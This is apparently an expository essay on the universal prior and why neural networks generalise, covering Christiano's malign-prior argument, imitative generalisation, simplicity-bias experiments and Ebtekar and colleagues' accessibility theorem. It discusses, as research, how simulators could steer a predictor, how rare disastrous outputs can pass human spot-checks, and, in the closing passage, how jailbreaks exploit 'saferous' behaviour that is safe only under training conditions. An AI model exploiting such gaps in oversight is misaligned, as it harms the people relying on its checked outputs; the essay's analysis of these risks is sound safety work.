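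*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the goal as getting the answers that a person would give after learning from all the machine's data. Suppose we have records of past floods and want forecasts for next year. The usual method is to adjust a neural network until it fits the records, then apply it to next year's conditions. If those conditions are unlike the old ones, the forecasts depend on whatever bias the network happens to have. Christiano's method searches for a set of notes, Z, that a person could read. People judge how plausible the notes are, and also forecast individual cases on the assumption that the notes are true. The best notes are those that maximise

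log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all past cases,

where x is the information about a case and y is what happened. A network learns to imitate the people's forecasts, so they only have to make a sample of them. The sample includes cases from next year, drawn at random, so the network never has to extend its own bias to a new kind of case.

Here are three possible sets of notes, with invented numbers. The second column converts people's judgement of plausibility into bits.

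| Notes | Implausibility | Loss on past records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods follow heavy rain | 5 | 700 | 705 |
| Floods follow heavy rain on frozen ground | 12 | 600 | 612 |
| The same, until simulators interfere next year | 70 | 600 | 670 |

The third set fits the records exactly as well as the second, and it ranks lower only because people find it far-fetched. The method attacks the simulation argument at this step, since program length no longer gives the simulators any weight, however short their program is.

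For harder subjects, the notes might have to fill a library. Christiano suggested that one network could produce any passage of it on request, while two other networks debated what the library implied about a case and quoted short extracts to a human judge. He accepted a reader's comparison of human judgement to the universal prior's programming language and of the notes to the program. This answers the question of which machine to use but doesn't justify the answer, since people who grew up with the word "grue" would presumably find different notes plausible.

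People might also take the simulators seriously. Christiano thinks most people like us are in simulations if every copy counts equally, and he is unsure about more realistic ways of counting. If careful judges thought the third set of notes was only three bits less plausible than the second, it would have about an eighth of the second set's weight.

Another difficulty is that the networks may imitate people imperfectly. Suppose people check N answers and then rely on 10N more. A network that randomly gave a disastrous answer once in every 10N times would have a 90 per cent chance of passing all the checks, and then a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one disastrous answer. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate solution, but he thought his method still helped, because without it people couldn't even tell which answers were right. One reader also worried that if the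 networks' own bias is malign, it could shape the search for notes and hide the same flaw in the prior they learn.

Searching for good notes may also be much harder than fitting a network directly. If so, people who skipped the search would have better predictors. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Refusing to be influenced

All these repairs change the predictor's beliefs. One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* would instead change the agent's policy so that it ignores simulators. They would then gain nothing by simulating it, much as blackmailers gain nothing from someone who never pays. The commenter calls simulators malign for an agent if, given its observations, a world in which they are simulating it is more probable than the real one. On this account, the probability that they are simulating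 the agent falls to zero once its policy ignores them.

The argument doesn't justify a probability of zero. In the original budget, the simulators lead by 60 bits. If one in a billion of them went ahead anyway, perhaps because they misjudged the agent, they would lose 30 bits and still lead by 30. To cancel the 60-bit lead, the agent's refusal would have to deter all but about one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

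The main objection is still that an agent has to choose its policy using beliefs that come from its prior. It can't dismiss those beliefs as adversarial, because that judgment would be another belief and would need support from the same prior.

The commenter replied that an agent's knowledge of its own policy can affect which world it expects to be in. In a well-known puzzle, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will leave a second box behind. If you know you will leave it, you should expect the money to be there. Similarly, an agent that knows it ignores simulators should expect not to be in a simulation. But to calculate this, the agent needs to know what would be different if its own program gave a different output, and the commenter conceded that nobody has a formal theory of that. The reply also depends on the agent already having a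 sound view of what simulators are like and how they respond to refusal, which is part of what the prior has to supply.

In another discussion, someone suggested that agents should discount every hypothesis in which they are being simulated, but accepted that those hypotheses are hard to define. Such a rule could also exclude the truth. Kosoy imagines finding that the only explanation for the exact value of some physical constant is that simulators like to simulate universes with that value. We would count this as evidence that we are being simulated, but an agent that ignored all simulators could never learn from it.

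Refusal is least useful when the machine only makes predictions. In the sealed room case, the simulators influence the people who read the machine's forecast of what the person in the room will conclude. Nobody threatens or bribes the machine, and it has no actions to withhold. The readers could deny the simulators this influence only by committing to ignore the forecast, and then they would have no reason to ask for it.

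## The universal prior as an explanation of why learning machines generalise, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have also used the universal prior to explain existing predictors. A large neural network often has far more parameters than training examples. Classical statisticians warn against this because a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit noise. Large networks can memorise randomly labelled data, yet those trained on real data usually predict new cases well.

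Classical learning theory doesn't explain why networks generalise. Its standard guarantees depend on how many different labellings a family of functions can produce, so they give no reason to prefer one family over another of the same size. Ebtekar and colleagues showed this with straight lines and an equally small family of cubics. Networks can approximate any function, but so can histograms, so that doesn't explain it either. An explanation has to show which functions networks tend to learn among the many that fit the data.

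### Random networks and simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that neural networks favour simple functions. They changed the title from a question to a statement in the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>). Their network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of them. They set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's prior probability in that network is how often it turns up before any training.

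Nobody can compute the description length of these strings, so Mingard and colleagues used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a file by finding repeated passages. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 scores much lower than a patternless one. They report that other measures of complexity give similar results.

In a network with fairly small random parameters, the probability of computing a particular function fell roughly as 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>, which cancels this fall, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function whose outputs are chosen by coin tosses is almost always complex.

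The cancellation has to be nearly exact. Suppose the probability of a function fell as 2<sup>−0.9K</sup>. Each ten bits of added complexity would give 1,024 times as many functions, each 1/512 as probable, so the more complex group would be twice as likely overall. Over a range of 100 bits, the most complex functions would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simplest ones. Mingard and colleagues produced a weaker bias of this kind by drawing the parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex ones.

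They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance. The network with small initial parameters predicted much better than the other when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

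Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of a network's bias towards simple functions without changing its design, and found that initial parameters drawn from a wider range led to worse predictions. This is better evidence that the bias helps networks generalise than a correlation between simplicity and success would be. They could also predict how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the untrained network's prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data, so training seems to have preserved most of the original bias. A wider range also led to worse predictions on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the full calculation, so the argument there is partly by analogy.

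The experiment addresses why networks generalise at all. Mingard and colleagues treat why one good network beats another as a separate question, and suspect that much of the recent progress in systems like GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds. Functions of seven inputs are also far too small to contain simulators, so these results give no evidence about whether a large network could contain one.

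### Networks trained on random programs

Researchers can also try to give a network this bias deliberately. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine, limiting program length, running time and output, and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output. A network that reached the lowest possible average log loss would make exactly the same predictions as a mixture of all those programs, and that mixture is a computable version of the universal prior.

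Grau-Moya and colleagues drew programs from a different distribution, which raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that the prior remains universal after this change, much as Sterkenburg's representation theorem implies.

Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other kinds of sequence. A separate test used sequences generated by random rules that depended on a varying number of recent symbols. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for such sequences, and the largest networks matched it. This comparison is clean because the optimum can be calculated exactly. There was no such check for the universal prior itself. The argument that the network would converge to this prior depends on two assumptions, that the network can represent the mixture and that training will find it. Grau-Moya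 and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

Ebtekar and colleagues add that the no-free-lunch results apply here too, so if such a network does well on sequences it hasn't seen, its success must be partly due to a bias it had before training.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, later proved that how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee a nearly ideal network keeps depends on how common the situation is. A network can predict a rare sequence badly even if its total log loss, averaged over the training distribution, exceeds the minimum by only 0.001 bits. Suppose the opening stretch of a computable sequence has a probability of 2<sup>−30</sup> under the ideal predictor, which is nearly certain of what follows once it has seen that stretch. If we replace the ideal predictor's next million predictions on this sequence with 50 per cent each, every replacement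 adds at most one bit of loss, but only in about one case in a billion. Together they add less than 0.001 bits to the average, so the altered predictor is still almost perfect on average even though it is useless for a million steps on this sequence.

The extra error in a given environment can grow in proportion to 2<sup>K</sup>, where K is the environment's description length, even when the average extra error is tiny. The error is more limited if conditions change only moderately after training. If no environment becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the error bound grows like log C + Cη, where η is the average excess loss. Li and Teng suggest that the difference between average error and error in particular environments is why systems can score well on benchmarks and fail badly in rare cases. They see this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks.

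*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for this kind of training, which has a prior over many possible universal priors and is as incomputable as Solomonoff's original. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect the universal prior to ordinary statistical models. A program can draw a model's parameters at random and then generate data from the model, so such models are among the hypotheses in the mixture. For any model that meets certain technical conditions, they constructed a program of this kind that assigns any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own.

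It follows that the universal prior's loss on n observations exceeds that of the model's best parameter setting by at most about λ log<sub>2</sub> n bits plus a constant. Here λ, the learning coefficient, acts as an effective count of parameters. In ordinary models it is half the actual number of parameters, but in others, including neural networks, it can be much smaller. If λ is 50, each doubling of the data adds at most about 50 bits to the bound. The result relates two measures of simplicity that had seemed unconnected. But it only bounds the universal prior's loss from above, and it doesn't show that trained networks resemble the universal prior.

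### Accessibility instead of simplicity

There is evidence that networks favour simple functions and that simple functions suit real data. This can explain past success without justifying the bias towards simplicity. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks generalise because real data and networks share a low-complexity structure. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but ask what the complexity is relative to. They also note that any argument from past success is circular in the way Hume described.

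Ebtekar and colleagues' own answer, which builds on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, replaces simplicity with accessibility, measured by how many bits it takes to point to something from the learner's present position. One pointer to the text of *Hamlet* is the text itself. A compressed file is shorter for someone with the right software, a web address is shorter still for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. Ebtekar and colleagues use the term "information vantage point" for everything the learner can draw on. A program on a computer with internet access can use a short command to fetch a language model, but not to fetch next year's share prices.

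To make this precise, they give the universal machine an extra tape, q, which holds all the information the learner already has. The prior M<sup>q</sup>(x) is the probability that a random program prints x when it can read q. The tape also makes the choice of machine matter less. If q already contains an interpreter for another language, a program can include the interpreter's address instead of the whole interpreter, which might reduce the overhead from 10,000 bits to a few dozen.

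A learner can have old data on its tape without having learned from it. Suppose that q holds a million zeros and the learner has to predict the first bit of a new sequence. M<sup>q</sup> still gives a 1 a substantial probability, because it must do nearly as well as predictors that only have to succeed on the new sequence. If the zeros are instead the beginning of the sequence itself, the probability of a 1 is very small. Restarting with the old data on the tape gives a separate guarantee for every new task, but the limit on the total regret then grows with the number of tasks. If the total matters, it is better to treat all the tasks as one long sequence.

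### What a better predictor would have to know

The main theorem compares M<sup>q</sup> with a rival predictor whose code is p, including any data stored in the code. Define the information that p has about the data x as

I(p : x) = log<sub>2</sub> [M<sup>p,q</sup>(x) / M<sup>q</sup>(x)],

where M<sup>p,q</sup> is the same prior with both p and q on the tape. This is the number of bits the ideal predictor would save on x if it could also read the rival's code. The theorem is that, for every x,

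loss of M<sup>q</sup> − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine. If M<sup>q</sup> loses 5,000 bits on some record, and would have lost 4,000 with p on its tape, the rival can beat it by at most 1,000 bits plus c.

The proof uses two short programs. The first makes the machine run whatever predictor is on its tape. A random program has a fixed chance of starting with this one, so an ideal predictor with only p on its tape loses at most a constant more than the rival. The second makes the machine ignore part of the tape, so adding q can raise the loss by at most another constant. M<sup>p,q</sup> therefore loses at most a constant more than the rival, and by definition its loss is I(p : x) bits lower than that of M<sup>q</sup>.

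The older regret bound used the length of the rival predictor's code, so it is too loose to be useful if that code contains a billion random bits for its internal coin tosses. Those bits add almost nothing to the new bound, because they don't help predict the data.

A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If a program of r bits, with access to q and a fair coin, writes the rival's code, the code's expected information about x is at most r bits plus a constant. The chance that the code exceeds this bound by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that a computer could simulate any physical process, so an engineer who designs a rival also counts as such a program. They conclude that no realistic method predicts substantially better than M<sup>q</sup>.

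They also consider a rival that approximates M<sup>q</sup> closely enough to work out the sequence that Putnam's recipe would build against M<sup>q</sup>. The rival could beat M<sup>q</sup> on that sequence, but it would first have to wait for the slowest programs to stop. The slowest five-state Turing machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. A six-state machine that eventually stops takes more steps than a tower of exponents whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

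The theorem covers only log loss. If the predictor has to name the next bit instead of giving a probability, Putnam's recipe makes it wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Over a million bits, that rule would make at least 500,000 fewer mistakes than the predictor, although neither rule contains significant information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a theorem for other kinds of loss to future work.

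They think current AI systems may roughly approximate M<sup>q</sup>, but describe the evidence as preliminary. Besides the work of Mingard and colleagues, they cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings produces functions that much narrower networks can compute. A narrow network is similar to a small circuit, which is related to a short program but isn't the same thing. Transformers that write out their reasoning come closer to universal machines, because the text serves as an external memory. Nobody has shown that the bias extends to short programs in general, or how the usual training methods affect it.

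### Boltzmann brains

An appendix applies this reasoning to cosmology. In a universe that stays disordered for long enough, chance motions will occasionally assemble a working but short-lived brain with false memories of an orderly past. Cosmologists call these Boltzmann brains. In some models of the universe they vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so simple counting suggests that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. Some cosmologists reject such models because that conclusion would undermine all our evidence about physics.

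Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from reasoning without an inductive bias, and would arise even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. Someone who gives every possible future equal weight should expect all apparent order to dissolve at the next moment. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help, because if we give equal weight to every physical state those laws allow, our beliefs describe a universe in complete disorder, now and at every later time.

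Even the power to choose the laws wouldn't help, as long as entropy, the physical measure of disorder, can't decrease. To record something, a memory has to overwrite what it held before, and the disorder this removes has to go somewhere else. A reasoner who gives all states equal weight knows of no orderly place to put it. With one gigabyte of blank memory, this reasoner could make some observations, but its beliefs could never be more than a gigabyte away from complete disorder. That is less than 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per kelvin, far too little to infer any large-scale structure in the world.

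A reasoner with the universal prior avoids this. Hutter's program that writes out all the whole numbers helps to explain why. A vast disordered universe contains a brain with exactly your memories, but picking it out takes about as many bits as writing the memories down. Describing an orderly world and your place in it takes far fewer bits. You can therefore know that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and still make ordinary inferences. Ebtekar and colleagues see no reason, then, to reject a cosmological model because it contains them.

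They make a good case that equal weights are a poor basis for the counting argument, but their positive argument works only for someone who already accepts the universal prior. David Wolpert, Carlo Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst prefer to start from rough facts about the Big Bang and the present day. Ebtekar and colleagues object that nobody observes those facts directly. The universal prior protects a reasoner from Boltzmann brains but not from simulators, because simulators can supply orderly data for as long as they choose.

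### Studying each learner's own bias

Sterkenburg, writing six months earlier, doubted that the universal prior helps to explain learning machines at all. He finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting, and reads them as showing that certain networks have a prior that resembles the one that goes with a popular compression algorithm and suits many real data sets. But he objects to treating this prior as a stand-in for the universal prior. Every computable predictor approximates some version of the universal prior, so approximating it doesn't distinguish networks that generalise from networks that don't. He thinks researchers should ask which data a particular bias suits and which it doesn't.

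The experiment supports him on this point. Both of its networks strongly favoured simple functions, so a general appeal to Occam's razor would have predicted success for both. They differed in the measured strength of that bias. But the explanation of why the strength mattered came from counting the functions at each level of complexity, so it relied partly on the mathematics of description length.

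Accessibility partly answers the objection that any method counts as an approximation. Once we fix the machine and the contents of the tape, we can no longer redesign the machine to favour a particular method. The number of bits the method loses relative to M<sup>q</sup> is then definite, even if nobody can calculate it.

The theorem doesn't settle which predictions to make. The two machines discussed earlier, U and V, exchange the weights of "all ones" and "1,000 ones, then zeros". After 1,000 ones, the learner using V assigns a high probability to a 0. If a 1 arrives, this learner loses 15 bits, which the theorem explains by saying that the predictor "all ones" contained information about the data that V's prior lacked. It would explain the U learner's loss in the same way if a 0 arrived, because it measures information with each learner's own prior. Ebtekar and colleagues wouldn't regard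 this as a refutation, since they accept that we can't be sure the world has any structure, and claim only that no realistic method does much better.

That claim resembles an older defence of induction by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who hoped to show that induction succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg considers a version in which the competing methods are all the computable ones, but Putnam's theorem shows that this version fails. M<sup>q</sup> has the same defect, because it does nearly as well as every accessible predictor but is not accessible itself. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that there is still no predictor somebody could run that does nearly as well as all the others, so Neth's dilemma still applies to real systems.

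They think the ideal can still guide engineers. Some image classifiers learn to recognise water birds by the water in the background. If M<sup>q</sup> would make the same mistake from the same pictures, a better algorithm won't help, and the engineers should supply the information that lets people avoid it. If M<sup>q</sup> would avoid the mistake, there may be a better general method to find. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires estimating what an incomputable predictor would do. Researchers can make the comparison directly only where they can calculate the optimum, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with context tree weighting.

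Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example in which the learner's own bias matters greatly. They define "saferous" behaviour, after Goodman's "grue", as behaviour that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout an AI system's training, every safe response it gives is also saferous, so the training data can't determine which of the two the system has learned. They observe that most methods of getting language models to ignore their safety training can be seen as changing such a condition. Their theorem limits how much better another predictor could do from the same information, but it doesn't show which rule a given network has learned. They want researchers to measure how far networks favour short programs before seeing any data, which is close to what Sterkenburg recommends.
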